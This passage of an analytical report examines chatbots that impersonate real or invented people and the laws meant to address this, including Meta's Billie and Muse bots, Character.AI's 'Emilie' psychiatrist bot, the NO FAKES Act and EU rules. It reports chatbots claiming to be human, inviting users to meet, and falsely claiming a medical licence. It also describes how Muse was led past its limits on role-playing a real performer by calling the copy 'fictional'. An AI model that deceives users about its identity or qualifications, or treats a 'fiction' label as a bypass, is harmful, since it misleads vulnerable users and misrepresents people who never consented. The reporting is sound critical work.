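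Meta withdrew the characters in less than a year but kept a version of Billie. The new version had a drawing of a different dark-haired woman and opened conversations with the same words. Meta declined to comment on Wongbandue's death, saying only that the character isn't Jenner and doesn't claim to be her.

That seems to be true, since nothing in the published parts of the transcript suggests that Wongbandue thought he was writing to Jenner. He believed an invented woman was real, so neither a celebrity's right of publicity nor a ban on impersonating real people would have protected him. Jenner's position is less clear. She lent her face to a character that Meta then kept running without it, and her representative wouldn't comment. Someone who agrees to play an AI character should ask what happens to it once her contract ends.

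Horwitz also obtained *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, an internal guide of more than 200 pages for Meta's staff and contractors on what its chatbots could do. It placed no restrictions on bots claiming to be real people or proposing to meet users. This helps to explain the celebrity bots, because Meta had a rule about how to label a bot imitating Taylor Swift, but the standards it used for training didn't prohibit the bot from claiming to be her.

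The document also permitted romantic conversations with children. Meta called those passages an error and removed them after Horwitz asked about them. It kept the rules that let bots flirt with adults and give them false information. Current and former employees said the policies reflected the company's wish to keep people talking to the bots. Two people said Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had complained that safety restrictions made the bots boring. Four months after Wongbandue's death, Big sis Billie invited a reporter who tried the chatbot to a real rooftop bar in Manhattan.

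### Muse and the "fictional" Vanniall

Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent, on 8 September 2026. It soon topped the US iPhone download chart (Pearl, 2026, *Meta's Muse AI Agents Sometimes Tagged in Human Contractors*). Two months later, 404 Media reported that Muse would role-play as a real woman and welcome every sexual advance.

*'No One Is Like This:' Muse Sexts While Roleplaying as Real People* (Cole, 2026) describes how Vanniall, an adult performer, tested Muse herself. Some of her fans had told her that they "practised" talking to her with chatbots, and she wanted to know what they were practising. She posed as a fan preparing to meet Vanniall at a convention and first asked Muse what Vanniall was like. Muse quoted her criticism of Meta in WIRED and mentioned her difficulty in getting AI deepfakes of herself taken down. It then agreed to play her.

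Muse kept to some limits at first. When the supposed fan asked for a Vanniall who never said no, Muse refused to treat a real person that way. The fan then suggested that Muse look up what she does in her work and let the character consent on that basis. Muse refused again: "Her work boundaries aren't personal consent to this roleplay."

The principle is well stated, but Muse still created a "fictional" version, which Cole describes as indistinguishable from the real Vanniall. This character agreed to everything and escalated each advance. Like Meta's parody label, the word "fictional" removed the restriction without changing what the user got.

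The chatbot also badly misrepresented Vanniall. At a real convention, a drunk fan tried to pull her towards the toilets and let go only after she had refused several times and mentioned security. In a fictional version of the same setting, the chatbot encouraged the fan. Unlike a job applicant who rehearses with an accurate model of his interviewer, a fan who rehearses with this chatbot learns something false about Vanniall, and she has to deal with him when he acts on it.

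She answers the objection that this is only a fantasy in *Meta Grants More Freedom to Chatbots Than Sex Workers (with Vanniall)* (Cole, 2026). She points out that her schedule is public, so people know where to find her, and that the fan in her test had asked to learn how to talk to women. A user who knows he is talking to a machine can still come away with a belief about how she would behave.

The evidence comes from people who were trying to get past the limits, though Cole says it took only "light prompting". Cole also tried it and found the result disturbing too (Cole, 2026, *'Way more terrifying than I expected'*). Two such tests can't show how often this happens, but they do show that a determined user can get past the limits, and a fan who wants this scene has good reason to keep trying. Muse's later statement that it had crossed a line adds little evidence, since chatbots readily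 produce apologies that fit the user's complaint.

Meta had already defended sexual conversations in Muse when WIRED asked about them in October. *Muse成人對話引爭議，Meta區分私密聊天與社群推廣* (林, 2026) summarises two statements. One spokesman said that adults could choose such conversations and that Meta wouldn't block lawful adult behaviour. Another, replying to performers who complained that Meta restricts their accounts for much less, distinguished private chats with an AI from promoting sexual services on social media.

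Both statements are about the user. An adult may well be entitled to a private sexual conversation with a chatbot, but that doesn't settle whether the chatbot may imitate someone who never agreed to it. Muse's terms require users to be adults, forbid intimate images made without consent, and prohibit violations of other people's privacy. Vanniall would have to rely on the broader privacy clause, because a written scene isn't an image.

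Meta has moved faster when many people objected at once. In July 2026 it released an image generator that could draw on anyone's public Instagram account unless they had switched the setting off. *Meta pulls Muse Image AI after Hollywood privacy backlash* (Stan, 2026) reports that actors, SAG-AFTRA and the talent agency CAA protested, and Meta withdrew the feature within three days. The Identity Theft Resource Center's *The Weekly Breach Breakdown* reports that Meta said it had meant to give people control over their content and had "missed the mark". Vanniall has no agency or union campaign behind her. Cole reports that since she spoke up, Meta has restricted her own Instagram and Facebook accounts more than ever.

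### Does a disclaimer make everything fiction?

Companies that run persona chatbots generally respond to complaints like these by arguing that the characters are fictional, that every chat carries a notice to that effect, and that users who have read it can't reasonably believe what a character tells them.

A lawsuit in Pennsylvania tests this defence in a case that does not involve a stolen identity. In May 2026 the state sued Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, a platform where users have built more than 18 million chatbot characters. The suit concerns "Emilie", an invented character described on the site as a doctor of psychiatry. No real psychiatrist has complained that the bot copied her.

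The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes a state investigator's conversation with Emilie, a chatbot he found by searching for "psychiatry" on a free account. He wrote that he felt sad, empty and tired, and the bot mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. When he asked whether it could assess him for medication, it replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". It claimed a degree from Imperial College London and a British medical registration. When he asked whether it was licensed in Pennsylvania, it said yes and gave a false licence number. By mid-April, the character had about 45,500 interactions with users.

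A spokesperson told Bloomberg Government that the characters were meant for entertainment and role-play and that every chat had prominent disclaimers (*Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice*). The law firm Dechert explains that such disclaimers matter legally because someone told that a conversation is fictional can't reasonably claim to have relied on it.

This argument has some merit. An actor who plays a surgeon on television doesn't need a medical licence, even if a character asks to see one. The line "You are her patient" on Emilie's page reads like the start of a game. The investigator's question about a licence could also have been part of the game, and its wording doesn't show whether it was.

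But a person with depression could ask the same question sincerely, and a bot that stays in character would give a false answer to someone who may be deciding whether to see a doctor. Briefly breaking character to say that it is an AI with no licence does much less harm, because a player can then resume the game. A chatbot should therefore give the true answer whenever a question about its identity or qualifications might be sincere, which would also have protected Wongbandue.

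Pennsylvania's claim also avoids the argument about reliance. It rests on the state's Medical Practice Act, which forbids practising medicine, or offering to, without a licence. Under the Act, a court can stop the practice without proof that anyone was injured, so the state doesn't have to find a patient who believed Emilie. Character Technologies could still argue that a labelled fictional character isn't offering medical care, or that the user who wrote Emilie is responsible for it. Those arguments seem stronger than the one about reliance.

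404 Media found that therapy bots made by users of Instagram's AI Studio listed qualifications when asked about their credentials, and senators demanded that Meta investigate.

A New York bill, S7263A, would prevent chatbot operators from escaping liability for some kinds of advice by telling users that they are talking to a machine. Operators could face penalties of up to $15,000 a day. The bill passed the state Senate on 26 May 2026 and still needed the Assembly's approval when Dechert wrote about it.

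The defence fails for the person depicted because a notice can correct only what the user believes, and Vanniall's complaint doesn't depend on anybody mistaking Muse for her. Calling the copy fictional may make matters worse, as it did in her test, because the chatbot may then drop limits that it applies to real people. Fiction about real people can be legitimate, and political satire would suffer if politicians could veto it. But a private sexual scene with a performer's double has a much weaker claim to protection than satire, which comments on its target.

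Courts have not yet decided how far the fiction argument reaches, though a Florida case came close. The mother of a 14-year-old boy blamed his death on a Character.AI bot modelled on a character from *Game of Thrones*. The company argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech ruled out all her claims. According to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), the judge declined in May 2025 to treat the bot's output as protected speech at that stage. She also let the mother pursue claims about defects in the app, such as a lack of age checks, rather than the ideas expressed in it. The parties then settled, and the mother formally dropped the case in October 2026.

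Pennsylvania's suit could also end without an answer. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, and there appears to be no reported ruling on the injunction the state requested. The company now wants to sell its users' data, and Pennsylvania is among the 41 states that oppose the plan, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) notes that users told the fictional characters about their real mental health, relationships and emotional struggles.

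## The NO FAKES Act and other laws on digital replicas

The NO FAKES Act is a bill that would let people control realistic computer-generated copies of their voice and appearance. It is the closest Congress has come to the federal law that the performers' union wants. Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* traces the bill from a discussion draft in 2023 through versions in 2024 and 2025, neither of which passed, to a new version in May 2026. The bill would not cover a person's name, opinions or way of writing, which many chatbots copy.

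### What counts as a digital replica

The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), as amended by the Judiciary Committee in June, defines a digital replica as a new, computer-generated, highly realistic representation that people can readily identify as a particular person's voice or visual likeness. The representation must appear in a recording, image, video or transmission. Either the person must not have actually performed in it, or someone must have changed the fundamental character of what the person did. The bill's right over digital replicas would belong to everyone, living or dead, whether or not they are famous.

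The bill would prohibit making a replica available to the public without permission. It would also prohibit offering a product that is designed mainly to make unauthorised replicas of specific people, is marketed for that purpose, or has little other commercial use. This product rule would not normally cover a general voice or image generator, and the bill would protect the generator's maker from liability for replicas that users publish.

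The definition treats three familiar products very differently:

| Product | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Public twin with a person's voice and face | Yes | It reproduces both, so it needs her permission |
| Text-only chatbot in someone's name | No | It has neither her voice nor her face |
| Assistant that privately models its user | No | It has neither, and nobody else can use it |

If AI Mark had operated in the US, Mark Sewards's permission would have made it lawful. Jeremy Allaire's twin imitates his writing, so it would fall outside the bill even if a stranger had built it. Grammarly's Expert Review, the subject of Julia Angwin's lawsuit, would also fall outside it, as would the written scene in which Meta's Muse played the performer Vanniall. Meta's celebrity bots fall partly within the bill, because their realistic pictures of actors in lingerie were digital replicas but the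 messages presented as coming from those actors were not.

A private assistant could meet the definition if it began to phone its user's landlord in the user's voice. The bill still might not apply, because it restricts "public display, distribution, transmission, or communication". If "public" modifies every item in that list, the bill may not cover a call to one landlord or a criminal's call to one grandmother in her grandson's voice. The grandmother couldn't sue either way, because that right would belong only to the depicted person, anyone who holds rights in that person's voice or likeness, a child's parent or guardian, and some record companies.

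### Licences in life and after death

A living person couldn't sell this right outright or lose it in bankruptcy, but she could license it for up to ten years at a time. She would have to sign a written licence that describes the intended uses in reasonably specific terms. For someone under 18, the limit would be five years, a court would have to approve the licence, and it would end when the person turned 18. A union agreement that deals with digital replicas could replace these rules.

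The requirement for a specific description would have helped with AI Mark's dating profile, because a licence for a twin that discusses policy and casework doesn't obviously permit one that presents its owner as single.

The NO FAKES Act would give people no right to end a licence early, so anyone who changed their mind would depend on the contract. Danaher and Nyholm's test for permissible twins, by contrast, lets people withdraw consent at any time. The bill would also let recordings made under a licence stay in use on the same terms after it expires. A live twin's old videos could therefore remain online, but each new answer would seem to be a new replica that needs fresh permission.

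When a person dies, the right passes to their heirs for ten years. The heirs can renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years after the death, if they show authorised public use of the person's voice or likeness in the previous two years. A record or film still on sale counts as public use. A famous singer's heirs could therefore easily renew the right for decades, while most families would lose it after the first ten years. Someone who wants no digital twin after her death could leave the right to a relative she trusts to refuse every offer, but the bill gives her no way to register the refusal herself.

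Bianca's grandmother, in the invented story about the app MaNana, would get no protection at all, because the app imitated only her messages.

### Notices, takedowns and penalties

Someone who finds an unauthorised replica on a site such as Instagram would send the site a notice that identifies the person and the material. The site would have to remove the material as soon as "technologically and practically feasible". Sites built around users' uploads would also have to remove later copies that match the removed material's digital fingerprint, an identifier calculated from the file, but they wouldn't otherwise have to search for replicas. The person who posted the material could send a counter-notice. The site could then restore the material, but only after at least 14 days and only if nobody had sued.

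The bill counts as an intellectual property law, which removes the protection that US websites normally have under Section 230 from liability for their users' posts. A violator would owe at least the following:

| Violator | Minimum payment |
|---|---|
| Individual | $5,000 per work |
| Platform that tried in good faith to follow the takedown rules | $25,000 per work |
| Platform that didn't | $5,000 per copy or showing, up to $750,000 per work |
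| Any other company | $25,000 per work |

If the injured person's losses and the violator's profits come to more, she can claim those instead.

These amounts are easier to apply to songs and videos than to chatbots. A talking digital twin makes a new recording every time it replies, and the bill doesn't specify whether 10,000 replies count as one work or 10,000. An ordinary company could owe $25,000 under the first reading and $250 million under the second.

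Platforms become liable only after they receive a notice or court order, or deliberately avoid one. For sites built around users' uploads, this condition also applies to material that users didn't upload. Read literally, it would have let Meta publish the Taylor Swift bots that its own product leader built without being liable for any replicas they produced until someone sent a notice. Congress may not have intended that, since for other services the same clause covers only material from users or third parties.

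The bill is much stricter about labels. A company can't defend itself by saying it told users that a replica was unauthorised or AI-generated. This rule would defeat the argument that a disclaimer turns everything into fiction, at least where a bot has a real person's voice or face.

### A satirical chatbot of a senator

The exceptions cover news, public affairs and sports reports to which the replica is relevant. They cover documentaries and biographies unless these give the false impression that the person took part. They also cover "bona fide commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire, or parody" that is consistent with the public interest, and brief or negligible uses. None of them applies to sexually explicit conduct.

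Supporters argue that people need a single national right because copying a voice has become easy. S&P Global (2026) describes a coalition of Hollywood, the recording industry and large technology firms. The bill would let record companies with exclusive contracts sue over copies of their artists, and it would give technology firms protection for general-purpose tools. Senator Marsha Blackburn, one of the two lead sponsors, presents the bill as a defence against scams and denies that it threatens free speech. Her office's *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* lists the counter-notice among the changes made in 2026 to protect speech.

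The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, urged the committee not to advance the bill. It argued that the law would "make it easier to suppress commentary, satire and other lawful speech", as quoted by Complete Music Update (2026).

Suppose a senator named Tom Hartwell votes to cut flood insurance, and some comedians publish a chatbot that imitates him. When a user asks about the vote, the chatbot offers to sell them a sandbag. If it only produces text, the NO FAKES Act doesn't affect it. If it has Hartwell's cloned voice and a realistic moving face, it is a digital replica, and the comedians have to rely on the bill's exception for satire.

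They would probably win in court, though a chatbot is a riskier form of satire than a sketch because nobody approves each line. When a user asks about school meals, the chatbot might give a plausible answer that isn't funny, and a clip of it could circulate as Hartwell's real position. The bill doesn't specify whether a court should judge the single answer or the whole chatbot.

The comedians face a bigger problem before they reach a court. Hartwell's office can complain with an electronic signature, but to respond, the comedians need a physical signature witnessed by a notary and must swear under penalty of perjury that they believe the removal was a mistake. The platform must then wait two weeks before restoring the chatbot, and it can still decide not to. If the complaint arrives ten days before an election, voters won't see the chatbot again in time.

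The platform loses little by removing the chatbot, but could have to pay $25,000 if it leaves the chatbot up and a court disagrees with the comedians. The bill reduces the penalty for a platform that reasonably but wrongly believes something isn't a digital replica. As worded, it doesn't do the same for a platform that reasonably believes a replica is satire. Hartwell can also ask a court clerk to order the platform to identify anonymous comedians before any judge has considered whether they broke the law.

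However, anyone who knowingly sends a false notice owes at least $25,000, and sending one without considering the exceptions in good faith counts as doing so knowingly. That should deter careless complaints, but it won't stop a senator's staff who sincerely believe the chatbot has gone too far.

The sponsors' case is stronger if the chatbot isn't satire. If someone gave it Hartwell's voice and had it tell voters that he had withdrawn from the race, no exception would apply, and a small "AI-generated" label wouldn't excuse it. The bill could keep that protection and do less harm to satire if it dropped the notary requirement, excused reasonable mistakes about what counts as satire, and let platforms leave disputed political material up until a judge had reviewed it.

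### One senator's objection

The Judiciary Committee approved the bill by unanimous voice vote on 18 June 2026, according to Donaldson (2026), writing for the law firm Holland & Knight. However, Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right* reports that the Republicans Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt raised free speech concerns, and that the Democrat Alex Padilla commented on the duties the bill would place on platforms.

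On 30 September, Blackburn asked the Senate to pass the NO FAKES Act by unanimous consent, which any single senator can block, and Cruz blocked it. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), relaying a report by Politico, describes his worry that the law might apply to satire from sites such as The Onion, or to the AI-generated images and videos that President Trump posts. Cruz had voted for the bill in committee. The other lead sponsor, Chris Coons, replied that it had already been through hearings, technical review and committee amendments.

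The objection blocked the shortcut, but the bill could still pass. Senate leaders could schedule an ordinary debate and vote, which takes days of floor time and usually needs 60 senators to end the debate. The House of Representatives would also have to pass the bill. It will lapse if both chambers haven't passed it by the time the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Sponsors could reintroduce it in the next Congress, but it would get a new number and go back to committee, and the unanimous vote wouldn't carry over.

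### State laws

Other laws already cover some of the same ground, and a few reach products that the NO FAKES Act would miss.

| Law | Status | Protects the depicted person? | Protects the user? | Reaches a text-only chatbot? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | In force since July 2024 | Yes | No | If it uses her name in advertising |
| California's publicity and replica laws | Newest rules described here in force since January 2025 | Yes | No | If it uses her name commercially |
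| New York's publicity and replica laws | Newest rules described here in force since January 2025 | Yes | No | If it uses her name commercially |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Main duties apply since August 2026 | Only indirectly | Yes | Yes |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Applies since May 2018 | Yes, while she is alive | Yes | Yes |
| Denmark's rules on imitations | Proposed in 2025; unclear whether in force | Yes | No | No |

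Tennessee's Ensuring Likeness, Voice and Image Security (ELVIS) Act is the closest law to the federal NO FAKES bill. It covers imitations of a voice as well as recordings of the real one. It also applies to tools whose main purpose is making unauthorised copies of people. Unlike the NO FAKES Act, it protects names too, though mainly against use in advertising and fundraising.

California's older publicity statute, one of the laws behind Angwin's suit, covers names, voices and likenesses. Two more California laws took effect on 1 January 2025. One requires the heirs' permission to use a digital replica of a dead celebrity in a film or sound recording, for up to 70 years after the death. The other covers contract clauses that let an employer use a person's replica for work she would otherwise have done herself. Such a clause is unenforceable if it doesn't describe the uses reasonably specifically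 and she had no lawyer or union to negotiate for her.

A similar contract rule took effect in New York on the same date. Since 2021, the state has also restricted some digital replicas of performers for 40 years after their deaths. These laws don't protect a user who believes she is talking to a real person. New York separately requires companion chatbots to remind users regularly that they aren't talking to a human, which addresses that problem but gives no rights to the person a chatbot imitates.

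The NO FAKES Act would override state-law claims about digital replicas in "expressive" works such as films and songs. It exempts laws that existed on 2 January 2025, a cutoff that narrowly includes California's two newest laws and New York's contract rule. States could also keep or pass laws on sexually explicit replicas and on replicas used in elections. For other expressive works, states could not later add stronger protection than the Act provides.

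### Disclosure and data protection in Europe

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must also disclose that it is artificial. The Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or altered images, audio or video that would falsely appear authentic. For obviously satirical or artistic work, the disclosure can be discreet so that it doesn't spoil the work.

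A company could comply with Article 50 and still copy someone against her will, because the article doesn't require her permission. The experiments on disclosure suggest that a plain label may not help users much either. Article 50 also requires the chatbot notice by the first interaction but doesn't expressly require a reminder. The warning that scrolled off Thongbue Wongbandue's screen met that deadline, but a company that then lets its chatbot insist it is human has hardly informed him clearly.

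Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable living person, not only their voice or face, so it can apply to all three products that the NO FAKES Act treats differently. A company must keep the data accurate and have a legal basis for using it, such as consent or a legitimate interest that the person's own interests don't outweigh. The person can ask for a copy, have errors corrected and, in some circumstances, object or have the data deleted.

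The user of a private assistant has these rights. She could ask for the inferences a company has stored about her values or weaknesses, including any that the assistant's summary leaves out. When a text-only chatbot uses someone's name, the rights belong to the person it depicts. A European performer in Vanniall's position could argue that a bot accepting every advance in her name spreads false information about her sex life, which is a category of data with extra protection. The company would probably reply that the scene is fiction, and the law makes allowances for artistic expression and journalism.

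The GDPR also gives rights to people who appear in a twin's data without having agreed to it. If the woman from the earlier examples builds a twin from her texts, her use of her brother's messages at home may be exempt as a purely personal activity, but the company that processes them is not exempt. The UK has its own version of the GDPR, so constituents could ask what data AI Mark's makers held about them.

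These rights are hard to use because data is difficult to remove from a trained model and the person has to discover that the twin exists. If the company refuses their request, they also have to persuade a regulator or a court to act. The GDPR doesn't protect dead people's data, though member countries can make their own rules for it.

### Denmark's proposal

In June 2025 the Danish government announced plans to amend the country's copyright law to protect people against digital imitations. Under the proposal, nobody could publish a realistic digital imitation of a person's appearance or voice without that person's consent, whether or not the person was famous. There would be exceptions for satire and parody, and the protection would last for 50 years after the person's death. A separate rule would protect performers against digital imitations of their performances.

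The government planned for the rules to take effect on 31 March 2026, but it is unclear whether they did. The proposal would protect ordinary people for longer after death than the NO FAKES Act, because their heirs wouldn't have to keep using a dead relative's face in public to renew the protection. Like the Act, it doesn't cover written imitations. A Danish teacher could object to a video of herself giving a lesson she never gave, but if a chatbot used her name to give pupils bad advice in writing, she would have to rely on data protection and other laws.
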